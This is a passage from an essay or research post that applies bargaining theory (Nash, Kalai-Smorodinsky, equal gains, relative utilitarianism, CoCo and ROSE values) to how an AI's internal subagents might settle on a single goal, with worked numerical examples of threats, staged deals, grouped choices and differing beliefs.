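- The equal-weight sum maximises u₁ + u₂ and ignores the disagreement point.

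Each condition is met at one point on the frontier, where u₁² + u₂² = 100. For the Nash solution, c = √x satisfies 4c² − c − 2 = 0, which gives c ≈ 0.843 and x ≈ 0.71. An agent maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities would choose the same point if its weights were, again, in the ratio of the utilities there.

| Rule | Share of subagent 1 | Utilities | Weight of subagent 1 relative to subagent 2 |
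|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | (7.07, 7.07) | 1.00 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.68 | (8.26, 5.64) | 1.46 |
| Nash | 0.71 | (8.43, 5.38) | 1.57 |
| Equal gains | 0.83 | (9.11, 4.11) | 2.22 |

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), all four rules would have split the computing time equally.

If the subagents merge into a maximiser, the weights matter more than the share, because the agent applies them to everything it does afterwards. Suppose it later chooses between giving subagent 1 three more units of utility and giving subagent 2 five more. With the Nash weights it favours subagent 2, since 3 × 1.57 is about 4.7, which is less than 5, but with the equal-gains weights it favours subagent 1, since 3 × 2.22 is about 6.7. The agent applies these weights even if the new choice has nothing to do with computing time and the habit that produced them disappeared long before.

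The rules differ because each violates a different axiom. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options the parties would not have chosen leaves their agreement unchanged. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and a designer caps subagent 1's share at 0.8. The Nash solution stays at an equal split, which is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives subagent 1 a share of only 0.44, because its best possible result has fallen from 10 to 8.94. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead satisfies monotonicity, which means that a party never ends up with less when more outcomes become feasible and the other party's best result stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old argument in its favour, that a party's best attainable result affects what it aspires to. Treutlein is not persuaded that having better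 options entitles a party to more.

The equal-gains rule is not scale covariant, so its result depends on the units of utility. If we write subagent 1's utility as 20√x, its share falls from 0.83 to 0.64. Maximizing the equal-weight sum has the same weakness, and it can also leave a subagent worse off than it would be with no deal. If subagent 1 got a utility of 8 from habit instead of 5, maximizing the sum would still give it 7.07.

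The number of subagents can also affect the result. Suppose subagent 1 turns out to be two subagents with identical preferences. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution multiplies three gains, and the share for the pair's shared goal rises from a half to two thirds. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it stays at a half. Treutlein counts this against Kalai-Smorodinsky, arguing that two parties should get more than one. That makes sense for separate people or civilisations, but when subagents are only a way of describing an agent, the modeller may be free to count one as two. The weighted Nash rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use avoids this problem, because dividing a party's power between identical copies changes nothing, but it requires the modeller to specify how much power each subagent has.

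The bargaining process itself might select a rule. Treutlein reviews a standard model in which the parties take turns making offers, with some chance that talks break down after each refusal. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. In a version where the parties are impatient, the more impatient one has the weaker position. If an AI's subagents really exchanged offers like this, we could predict the Nash solution without having to argue for its axioms. But if training changes the balance between subagents without any exchange of offers, the model gives no reason to expect the Nash solution.

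### Gains and sacrifices

Even parties who accept Nash's axioms can disagree about how to apply them. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to divide $5 million in savings. The larger company asked for 80% because money mattered less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%. The first argument equalises each side's gain over having no deal, while the second equalises each side's sacrifice relative to its best possible result.

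Nalebuff shows that Nash's axioms can give different answers when applied to gains and when applied to sacrifices. In his example, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, and Abe wants only two thirds. Applied to gains, the axioms give each of them half, because the problem would be symmetric if Abe wanted the whole serving, and his smaller appetite only removes options they would not have chosen. Applied to sacrifices, the same axioms give Abe one third and Bea two thirds.

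Two other rules give the same answer from both perspectives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Abe 0.4 of the serving, so each person gets 60% of their best possible result. Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utility from 0 for no deal to 1 for their best result, then maximises the sum. It gives Abe the full two thirds, because until he has had enough, a given amount of broccoli adds more to his scaled utility than to the other person's. Nalebuff proves that, under a weaker version of Nash's axioms, any efficient rule that gives the same answer from both perspectives must pick a point between these two. For the subagents with a disagreement point of (5, 0), subagent 1's share must therefore be between 0.68 and 0.75.

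Experiments with people don't settle which perspective is fairer. Nalebuff cites one in which people dividing tokens came closer to equal sacrifices, and another in which eight of nine results were at or near equal gains. If human negotiators don't agree on a perspective, we can't assume an AI's subagents will.

### Putting utilities on a common scale

One attraction of relative utilitarianism is that it is compatible with the expected utility axioms, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are not. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proves that no ranking that satisfies these axioms always has exactly the Nash choices, or exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky choices, at the top. The proof uses a case like Garrabrant's indivisible good, where both rules choose a fair coin flip over either outcome for certain. An expected utility maximiser could therefore use either rule once to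 set its weights, but could not reapply it to each new problem.

The paper therefore looks for a ranking that satisfies the expected utility axioms, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike, in the sense that it stays the same if two individuals swap preferences. No method can do this while also ignoring both which options are currently available and what people think of the options that aren't. The paper relaxes these two restrictions one at a time, as little as it can. In each case, the extra information can matter only if it includes an option that lies outside the range of the others for some individual. Provided there are enough possible options (at least eight for two individuals), each relaxation leads to a unique method. Both methods add up utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but they set the scale differently:

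- The first method sets 0 and 1 at each individual's worst and best options on the current menu.
- The second sets them at each individual's worst and best options among all those that are possible in the setting, whether or not they are available now.

For bargaining, the paper recommends the first method, with a menu of every option that both parties like at least as much as no deal. With a disagreement point of (5, 0), subagent 1's utility ranges from 5 to 10 and subagent 2's from 0 to 8.66. The weights are then 1.73:1, and subagent 1 gets exactly three quarters of the computing time. If the possible options are all the ways of dividing the computing time, the second method uses a range of 0 to 10 for both subagents, so the weights are 1:1 and the split is equal. The choice between these two methods changes the split more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions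 does.

Only the second method gives the agent one utility function for all its decisions. Under the first, each menu has its own scale, so the weights can change from one menu to the next. But the second method requires a list of every possible outcome, which may never be complete for an AI that keeps learning what it can do. If the AI discovers an outcome that would give subagent 2 a utility of 20, subagent 2's weight halves and its share of the computing time falls from a half to a fifth, even if that outcome isn't available yet.

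The paper also applies the first method to a person whose successive selves disagree about when to consume. Suppose two selves have one unit to consume over two periods. The earlier self values both periods equally, with utility √c₁ + √c₂, and the later self cares only about the second, with utility √c₂. The earlier self would prefer an equal split. Dividing each self's utility by the most it could get and maximizing the sum puts about 85% of the consumption in the second period, because both selves value consumption then. This result depends on assuming that the later self does not care about the first period, and the paper leaves open whether that is plausible.

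Treutlein objects to choosing a compromise by scaling utilities, because a party can end up worse off than with no compromise. In one example, two players get (0, 0) without a deal, and the alternatives give them (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The two players' utilities vary equally, so scaling them by their variance leaves the weights equal. The sum is then highest at (−1, 3), which the first player would refuse. The bargaining method in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* avoids this by excluding options that are worse than no deal for either party, but this brings back the need for a disagreement point.

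### Making the disagreement point worse on purpose

A subagent that understands how the disagreement point affects the result has a reason to change that point before bargaining. Suppose subagent 1 finds a way to damage subagent 2's work, so that without a deal subagent 2 gets −5 instead of 0. Subagent 1 gains nothing from the damage itself, and the possible divisions of the computing time don't change.

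| Rule | Subagent 1's share without the threat | Subagent 1's share with the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Nash | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Sum scaled to the current menu | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Equal gains | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Under the equal-gains rule, subagent 1 gets all the computing time, and subagent 2's only gain is avoiding the damage. Only the equal-weight sum is unaffected by the threat. Scaling utilities over all possible options would also keep the threat from changing the result if the damage were already one of those options. If it were a new option, subagent 2's scale would widen from 10 units to 15, and subagent 1's share would rise from 0.50 to 0.69.

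Nash analysed such threats in 1953. In his model, both sides first commit to what they will do if talks fail, knowing that the result will be the disagreement point for the Nash solution. Treutlein gives an example in which two players get (3, 3) if each does what is best for itself given what the other does. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But the second player can threaten an action that would change the disagreement point to (−3, 2). The Nash solution is then (2.5, 4.75), which gives the first player less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. The threat works only if the second player can commit to the action, which would also lower its own payoff from 3 to 2. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to this kind of coercion.

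If there are more than two subagents, some of them can also put pressure on the rest by making a separate deal. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 at the disagreement point, and the Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third player gains most although it can do little for the others. The first two could guarantee themselves 5 each by making a deal without the third, so they have a reason to reject the Nash solution even though it gives them more than the disagreement point.

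The CoCo (cooperation and competition) value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed, makes the role of threats explicit. It applies when both sides can pay each other in a currency, such as money, that each values at a constant rate. The method splits their game into two parts whose payoffs add up to the original ones. In the cooperative part, both sides receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each side receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side's CoCo value is its result from full cooperation in the first part plus its result from an all-out contest in the second. The sides don't fight the contest, which only determines who pays whom.

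This always gives one answer, but it rewards inventing threats. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, points out that a side that gains a free way to do $1,000 of harm can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more options never hurts. More options can hurt in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If someone installs a steering wheel, the opponent can start demanding that this driver swerve some of the time.

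One remedy is to accept a disagreement point only if each side would be doing what is best for itself given what the other does. Each side could then expect the other to act as it had said it would if bargaining failed. But many games have several such points, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. A commenter said that parties would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, to move the disagreement point in their favour. The same commenter doubted that extreme threats are always empty, since an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance could commit to one. Garrabrant's married couple kept to their plan after it no longer suited them, and a subagent that can do the same could also carry out a threat.

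Diffractor then proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, in which the two sides can again pay each other. One side, chosen at random, moves first. It picks its action assuming the other will respond selfishly, then pays the other just enough to respond in the way that creates the most total value instead. The second side can improve on this by proposing the best joint plan overall, guaranteeing the first side what it would have had, and keeping the rest. The ROSE value is the average over the two possible orders. If the first side can destroy $1,000 of the other's payoff whatever the other does, the other becomes $1,000 cheaper to satisfy, but there is also $1,000 less to extract, so the first side gains nothing from the threat.

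If subagents have no currency to pay each other with, Diffractor's method uses the weights at a point on the frontier as an exchange rate. It looks for a point where both sides give up equal weighted amounts, measured from their best possible results. With a disagreement point of (5, 0), that point is close to (8, 6), where the weights are about 4:3. Subagent 1 gives up 2 units with a weight of 4, and subagent 2 gives up about 2.67 units with a weight of 3. Subagent 1's share is 0.64. The share doesn't change if subagent 1 threatens to reduce subagent 2 to −5, because the disagreement point in this method only limits how much each side can ask for, and the threat doesn't raise subagent 1's best result above 10.

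This protection is incomplete. A threat that punishes only some of the other side's responses can still benefit the threatener, but the benefit is roughly proportional to what the threatener could gain by acting, not to the harm. Someone who could gain $10 by a move that costs the other side $100 would get about $10 for not making it. The ROSE value also loses the guarantee that extra options never hurt. It can also give little to people who have already done their part. A commenter noted that a baker who would otherwise throw away a loaf gets one cent for it, unless the baker and the customer agreed on a price before baking.

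The ROSE method can also return several answers. Suppose two subagents get (0, 0) without a deal, and can choose between plans worth (1, 0), (0.9, 0.6), (0.6, 0.9) and (0, 1), or any lottery over them. The Nash solution is an even lottery over the two middle plans, worth (0.75, 0.75). The ROSE condition holds there with equal weights. It also holds at (0.6, 0.9), where subagent 1 gives up 0.4 with a weight of 1 and subagent 2 gives up 0.1 with a weight of 4, and at (0.9, 0.6), where the weights are reversed. A merged agent could therefore start out giving both subagents equal weight, or giving either one four times the weight of the other. Diffractor suggests that the parties hold another round of bargaining to choose among the answers, but is unsure what the disagreement point for that round should be.

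## Whether the order and grouping of decisions change the final goal

Two AIs could contain the same subagents, use the same bargaining rule and end up with the same options, but reach those options through different series of deals. If they then pursue different goals, knowing the subagents' preferences and the rule is not enough to predict those goals. Ngo expected the way goals develop to be highly sensitive to initial conditions, and in Petersen's trammelling, an agent's past choices restrict its later ones. Bargaining theory makes it possible to calculate the size of such effects.

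### Bargaining in stages

Suppose two subagents will eventually divide a unit of computing time. If subagent 1 gets a share x, their utilities are 10√x and 10√(1−x), and neither gets anything without a deal. At first they bargain over only one small task. Doing it subagent 1's way gives utilities of (6, 0), doing it subagent 2's way gives (0, 2), and a lottery can give any weighted average of the two. The feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 2), and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two ways, with expected utilities of (3, 1).

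When the computing time becomes available, the subagents bargain again, and they get (3, 1) if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises (u₁ − 3)(u₂ − 1) along the quarter circle, so it satisfies u₁(u₁ − 3) = u₂(u₂ − 1). This gives utilities of about (7.63, 6.46) and a share of 0.58 for subagent 1. If the small task had favoured subagent 2, with corners at (2, 0) and (0, 6), the first deal would have been worth (1, 3) and subagent 1's final share would have been 0.42.

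| First bargain | Subagent 1's final share: Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corners at (6, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Corners at (2, 0) and (0, 6) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The final options are the same in every row. Under the Nash solution, a merged agent with the first history would give subagent 1 about 1.18 times the weight of subagent 2, and one with the mirror-image history would do the reverse. A merged agent applies its weights to everything it does afterwards, so the two merged agents could also disagree about later choices.

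The equal-gains rule avoids this because it always gives both subagents the same increase. The first bargain gives them (1.5, 1.5) and the second adds 5.57 to each, so they reach the same point as if they had bargained once. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) made this property an axiom. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) states that if two feasible sets have the same disagreement point and one contains the other, bargaining over the larger set must give the same result as bargaining over the smaller one first and then using that agreement as the disagreement point for the larger one.

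Kalai used the axiom to characterise the proportional rules, which fix a ratio in advance, such as 1:1 or 2:1, and increase the parties' utilities in that ratio until no further increase is possible. These rules require a common unit of utility. If we write subagent 1's utility as 20√x, the equal-gains rule gives it a share of 0.20 instead of 0.50. The share is 0.20 after every possible first stage, so the result depends on the choice of units but not on the history. A rule that gave every gain to subagent 1 would depend on neither, but subagent 2 would have no reason to accept it.

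Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes bargaining theory as split at its core over whether utilities have meaningful units. Maximizing the sum of utilities requires such units, as the equal-gains rule does, but it doesn't fully satisfy Kalai's axiom if subagents can refuse to go below the disagreement point. Suppose the first task offers (8, 0) or (0, 2). The sum is highest at (8, 0), and subagent 1 will then refuse any division of the computing time that gives it a utility below 8. It therefore gets 0.64 of the time, although a single bargain would have given it 0.50. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that the only rules satisfying a weaker version of Kalai's axiom and several standard axioms are maximizing the sum of utilities with this right of refusal and the equal-gains rule.

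A subagent that foresees the effect of an early deal may refuse it. In the example, the (3, 1) deal guarantees subagent 2 a utility of 1 if the computing time never arrives, but lowers its utility from 7.07 to 6.46 if the time does arrive. If subagent 2 can instead wait and bargain from (0, 0) later, waiting gives it a higher expected utility when it thinks the chance of the time arriving is above about 62%.

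Rachmilevitch looks for rules that avoid this problem. The parties do not know whether extra options will become available, and meanwhile they want a contract that protects them if talks break down. Under a proportional rule, they can always find a contract that benefits everyone and doesn't affect the final agreement. Rachmilevitch proves that, given a few mild conditions, only proportional rules guarantee this. Under the Nash solution, a protective contract leaves the bargain over the small task unchanged only if subagent 1 gains three times as much from the contract as subagent 2. It leaves the bargain over computing time unchanged only if both gain the same amount, so no protective contract can leave both bargains unchanged.

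The size of the steps also matters. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies parties whose options expand gradually, with each agreement serving as the disagreement point for the next. As the steps become very small, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path. Over a tiny step the frontier is almost straight, and on a straight frontier both solutions give each party half of the most it could gain.

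If the computing time arrives in tiny slices, the subagents therefore split each slice equally. Subagents that start with nothing each end up with half of the total. If they have already divided the first tenth 9:1, which is worth (3, 1), subagent 1 gets half of the remaining nine tenths and finishes with 0.54 of the total, compared with 0.58 from a single bargain starting at (3, 1).

The result of gradual bargaining also doesn't depend on how quickly each subagent's utility levels off. Suppose subagent 1's utility is 10x, so that every slice of computing time is worth the same to it. A single Nash bargain maximises x√(1−x) and gives subagent 1 two thirds of the time, but bargaining slice by slice still gives it half. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the path depends only on how each party ranks the options, so the parties need no common unit and no measure of how strongly they prefer anything.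 For a single bargain between two parties, no efficient and symmetric rule can depend only on rankings. In gradual bargaining, the agenda, meaning the order in which options become available, replaces the information about strength of preference, and a different agenda can lead to a different result. Kalai's axiom is stronger because it requires the same result whatever the parties bargain over first.

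The order in which subagents merge can have a similar effect. Suppose three subagents each value a share y of the computing time at 10√y. If all three bargain at once, the Nash solution gives each a third. Now suppose subagents 1 and 2 first merge into an agent that maximises the sum of their utilities. When this agent bargains with subagent 3 as a single party, each side gets half, which leaves subagents 1 and 2 with a quarter each. Whichever subagent is left out of the first merger gets half. The order stops mattering if the merged agent keeps the bargaining power of both its members, but the rule then requires a record of who merged with whom.

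All of these effects require the earlier deal to survive if later talks fail. If it lapses and the subagents return to (0, 0), the first stage has no influence. A lapse seems more plausible for a temporary arrangement than for a trained habit, which would presumably continue until something replaced it.

### Settling several choices together

In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the result depends on whether the bargaining parties, which are two moral theories, settle two choices separately or together. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also donate $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She divides her credence equally between the two theories. According to total utilitarianism, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than supporting the homeless.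 According to a common-sense theory, killing one is much worse than letting two die, and supporting the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they rank the two options in opposite order each time. With each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice. Jenny therefore tosses two coins, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. Each of the four combinations of choices is equally likely, including killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories.

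If the theories bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets two die and donates to reducing extinction risk. Each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier is −10, and this compromise gives each theory 19 more than that. The product of these gains is 19 × 19 = 361, and no lottery has a higher product.

The separate bargains go wrong because each is struck without considering what is at stake in the other. The choice about killing changes the utilitarian score by 1 and the common-sense score by 19. A maximiser of a weighted sum of the two scores would be indifferent between the options, and so willing to toss a coin, only if it gave utilitarianism 19 times the weight of the common-sense theory. For the donation, the weights would have to be reversed, so no single utility function of this form fits both coin tosses.

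A sum with fixed weights gives the same answer whether Jenny considers the choices separately or together, as long as the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other. With equal weights, it selects the good compromise either way. Rescaling the values in every menu to run from 0 to 1 removes this advantage, because the two options in each separate choice then tie.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the Nash solution's sensitivity to how decisions are grouped a serious problem. Ideally a person would make every decision in life as part of one plan, but nobody can do this. A usable theory should therefore give roughly the same answer when applied to a smaller part of the problem, and there seems to be no privileged way to choose that part.

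In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) defends internal bargaining against this objection. He describes a student with 40% credence in a theory that prioritises reducing existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises reducing poverty. The student must choose a career and where to donate. If the theories bargain over these separately, each decision is split 40:60, but someone who divides a career between AI safety and international development is unlikely to succeed at either. If they bargain over both together, the student might specialise in one field and donate much more to the other. Plant takes this as a reminder that planning a life is complicated, even for people with no moral uncertainty. This is a fair defence of bargaining as an ideal, but it gives the student no way to decide which decisions to group.

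Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a rule for grouping called decisionism, under which a person's options are the plans they can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so the theories should bargain over all four, and only the good compromise is permissible. No human can decide on a complete plan for the rest of a normal lifetime, so the theories need not bargain over one. Kaczmarek and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about this reply, although they leave open what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

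Their reply concerns what a person should do, but self-interested subagents would also have a reason to group choices. In Jenny's case, linking the two decisions raises each party's expected score from 0 to 9. We can therefore expect subagents to bargain over as many choices as they can foresee and make binding agreements about. That number depends on how well the agent plans. An AI that starts with little foresight may separately settle some matters that a better planner would have traded against each other, and some of those early decisions may be irreversible.

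### Agreeing early or waiting

Subagents can also gain by making a deal before they know which choice they will face. Suppose a coin toss will give them one of the two small tasks from the staged example. One task offers (6, 0) or (0, 2), and the other offers (2, 0) or (0, 6). If they wait for the toss and then use the Nash solution, they get (3, 1) or (1, 3), so each expects 2. If they agree in advance that subagent 1 decides the first task and subagent 2 decides the second, each expects 3.

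| Rule | Expected utilities if they wait | Expected utilities if they agree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) |
| Nash | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Equal-weight sum | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

An early agreement doesn't always benefit everyone. Suppose instead that only subagent 1 cares about the second task, and that it gets 4 from that task whatever happens. If they wait, the Nash solution gives them (3, 1) or (4, 0), so they expect (3.5, 0.5). If they bargain in advance, the Nash solution is about (2.5, 0.83). Subagent 1 already expects to gain from the uncontested task, so it gets its way on the contested one with probability 1/6 instead of 1/2. Similarly, Garrabrant's married couple favoured Alice when choosing a city because Bob already had a good chance of a job he wanted. Here, subagent 1 would try to delay the negotiations and subagent 2 would try to hurry them.

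Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about rules that avoid such conflicts:

- If an efficient rule always gives the same expected utilities whether the parties agree before or after the uncertainty resolves, it maximises a weighted sum of utilities.
- If an efficient rule never makes anyone worse off for agreeing early, and it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it either maximises a weighted sum or equalises gains.

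To see why the first theorem holds, suppose the rule picks one point from each of two feasible sets, and a coin toss will decide which set the parties face. If it makes no difference whether they choose before or after the toss, the average of those two points is also what they would choose beforehand. Since the rule is efficient, that average lies on the frontier of everything they could plan in advance, so it maximises some weighted sum. It can do so only if each point maximises the same weighted sum within its own set, so the same weights explain both choices. The argument works for any number of feasible sets, so a single set of weights must explain every choice the rule makes.

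Harsanyi derived a weighted sum by assuming that the whole agent maximises expected utility. Myerson derived it from a property that subagents might want because it removes any incentive to stall or rush. Neither theorem determines the weights. For two parties, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) also work out how the rule must choose among options with the same weighted sum, which they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

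The equal-weight sum also has a drawback in the second example. It decides the contested task in subagent 1's favor, so the expected utilities are (5, 0) whether or not the subagents wait. Subagent 2 cannot gain by changing the timing, but it has no reason to accept this rule.

Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, calls Myerson's property "time independence". Pivato warns that, without comparable units, a subagent could get more just by reporting its utility in smaller units, which makes the numbers larger. Pivato's alternative, relative utilitarianism, needs no common unit, but its weights change from one bargain to the next, so by Myerson's theorem it cannot be time independent.

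Pivato also asks which rule people would choose if they faced a long series of random bargains and were equally likely to be in any position in each. They would prefer the plain sum of utilities to every other rule. For certain kinds of random bargain, they would also prefer relative utilitarianism to every other rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility. Subagents that already know what they want, and roughly how often they will get it, are not in that situation.

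### When subagents make different predictions

Myerson's argument assumes the subagents agree about how likely each choice is. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish respecting unanimous preferences before uncertainty resolves from respecting them afterwards. They also stress that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well to the standard economic framework in which people have their own probabilities.

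Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what an efficient deal looks like when the parties' probabilities differ. The paper contains an earlier version of the result behind the robot that gave the whole cake to whoever had predicted its colour. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights in the original deal, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two parties gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that each now expects according to its own beliefs. The machine therefore never has to decide whose beliefs are right.

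For example, suppose the subagents start with equal weights, and subagent 1 gives some event a probability of 0.8 while subagent 2 gives it 0.2. If the event happens, the weights become 4:1 and subagent 1 gets 16/17 of the computing time, or about 94%. If it doesn't happen, the weights become 1:4 and subagent 1 gets about 6%. Each subagent considers the outcome that favours it 80% likely, so each expects a utility of 8.25. An equal split would give each only 7.07, so both prefer to bet.

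If the subagents had waited until after the event to make a deal, a sum with equal weights would have given them an equal split whatever the outcome. So when their beliefs differ, the result depends on when they make the deal, even with a weighted sum.

The order of the evidence makes no difference. If subagent 1 gave a second, unrelated event a probability of 0.3 and subagent 2 gave it 0.6, the weights would end at 2:1 instead of 4:1 once both events had happened, whichever came first. The weights do depend on which events the agent observes, so two copies of an AI with the same subagents and the same contract could act on very different weights after a year of working in different places. Each would still be following the policy its subagents agreed to at the start, so an observer could say that the copies have two different goals or that they share one goal that depends on the evidence.

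Critch's result holds for any number of parties, combined one after another in any order. Merging subagents in a different order can change the weights, as it did when three subagents divided computing time, but the final goal still has the same form. The theorem does not determine the initial weights, and Critch notes that a policy that serves only one party also satisfies it.

The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice knew that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she would want to learn from him before betting, and might give up some influence in exchange for that information. Subagents that receive the same inputs probably have less private information than two countries do, so lasting disagreements between them would have to come from different starting assumptions or ways of interpreting those inputs.

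### When different histories lead to the same result

How much the history matters depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, which score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories. The frontier has a sharp corner at the middle option. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the weighted Nash solution is this option whenever the person's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving a little from the corner towards (1, 0) loses the second theory 0.7 for every 0.3 the first gains, which is worthwhile only if credence in the first is above 0.7. In Jenny's case the corner is sharper, and the good compromise is the solution for any credence between 0.05 and 0.95.

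A corner in the frontier can also keep earlier deals from changing the final outcome. Suppose two subagents have already agreed on (3, 1) or (1, 3), and then use the Nash solution on one of three frontiers. The first is ten times the size of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, the second is the quarter circle from the division of computing time, and the third is a straight line.

| Frontier | Result after (3, 1) | Result after (1, 3) | Weights that fit the results |
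|---|---|---|---|
| Corner at (7, 7) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) | Any ratio from 3:7 to 7:3 |
| Quarter circle | (7.63, 6.46) | (6.46, 7.63) | 1.18:1 and 1:1.18 |
| Straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) | (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 1:1 for both |

With the corner, both histories lead to the same compromise. An early deal would change the result only if it left one subagent with more than 7/3 times as much to gain from the compromise as the other. The quarter circle has no such threshold, so even a small change in the first deal slightly changes the result. On the straight line, the Nash solution also changes gradually. With a weighted sum, however, the subagent with slightly more weight gets everything, as in Ngo's cake example, so a very small difference in history can decide the whole outcome.

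However, two histories can lead to the same result but produce different goals. At the corner, weighting each subagent by one divided by its gain, as in Nash's proof, gives weights of 3:2 after the first history and 2:3 after the second. Two agents that merged with these weights would make the same choice here but could disagree about the next one. On the straight line, the two histories lead to different outcomes even though the weights are 1:1 both times. Someone who compared the agents' behaviour in a single choice could therefore miss a difference in their goals or see one that isn't there.

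Grouping many choices tends to remove sharp corners from the frontier. Each yes-or-no choice on which two subagents disagree adds a straight stretch, with a slope that depends on how much each has at stake. Jenny's frontier has a sharp corner because one of her choices matters 19 times as much to one theory, and the other matters 19 times as much to the other. If she also faced a third choice with equal stakes for both theories, a straight stretch would replace the corner. The compromise on her original two choices would survive, but a coin toss or earlier deals would decide the third. With hundreds of choices and a wide range of stakes, the frontier would be almost smooth. Subagents that bargain over everything at once should therefore agree firmly on issues that matter much more to one of them, while their history affects the issues where the stakes are close.

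Further bargaining does not correct these differences, because the subagents have no joint reason to reopen a deal on the Pareto frontier. They replaced the (3, 1) deal because the computing time offered both of them something better. Once they have agreed on (7.63, 6.46), every other division makes one of them worse off. Subagent 2 might point out that they would have split equally without the early task, but subagent 1 would lose by agreeing to an equal split. The mirror-image agent is just as stable at (6.46, 7.63). If the deal already includes the bets Critch describes, new evidence also gives the subagents no joint reason to renegotiate, because no further bet that the agent could settle would appeal to both.

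New resources can reopen a deal, with effects that depend on whether the subagents have merged. Suppose the computing time doubles after they have agreed on a 58% share for subagent 1. If they are still a coalition and use the Nash solution again, with their current utilities as the disagreement point, subagent 1's share of the total falls to about 54.5%, and the early deal gradually loses influence as more computing time becomes available. If they have already merged into a maximiser with weights of 1.18:1, the agent applies those weights to the new computing time as well, so subagent 1 keeps 58% of the total however much the supply grows.

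## Whether internal bargains can be enforced and honestly struck

The argument that subagents settle on one stable goal assumes that their contracts bind them and that each knows the others' utility functions. When people bargain, courts enforce their contracts, and records and past dealings reveal something about what each side wants. A single agent has no internal court, so something else has to hold its subagents to their deals and keep them from misstating their utilities.

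### Why a subagent would break a deal

Suppose two subagents value computing time in direct proportion to how much they get, and they toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets all of it. Each expects half before the toss, but the loser ends up with nothing, so it would prefer any fallback that gives it even a little. Ngo objected on these grounds to the idea that Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose maximiser to become, since the loser would have a strong incentive to back out. A deal can also fail because one side no longer needs the other. If subagent 2 helps subagent 1 now in return for help later, subagent 1 gains nothing by returning the help once it has what it wanted.

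Expecting a deal to be broken can do harm before anyone breaks it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can lead to war. A side that is about to weaken knows its rival will demand better terms later, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance.

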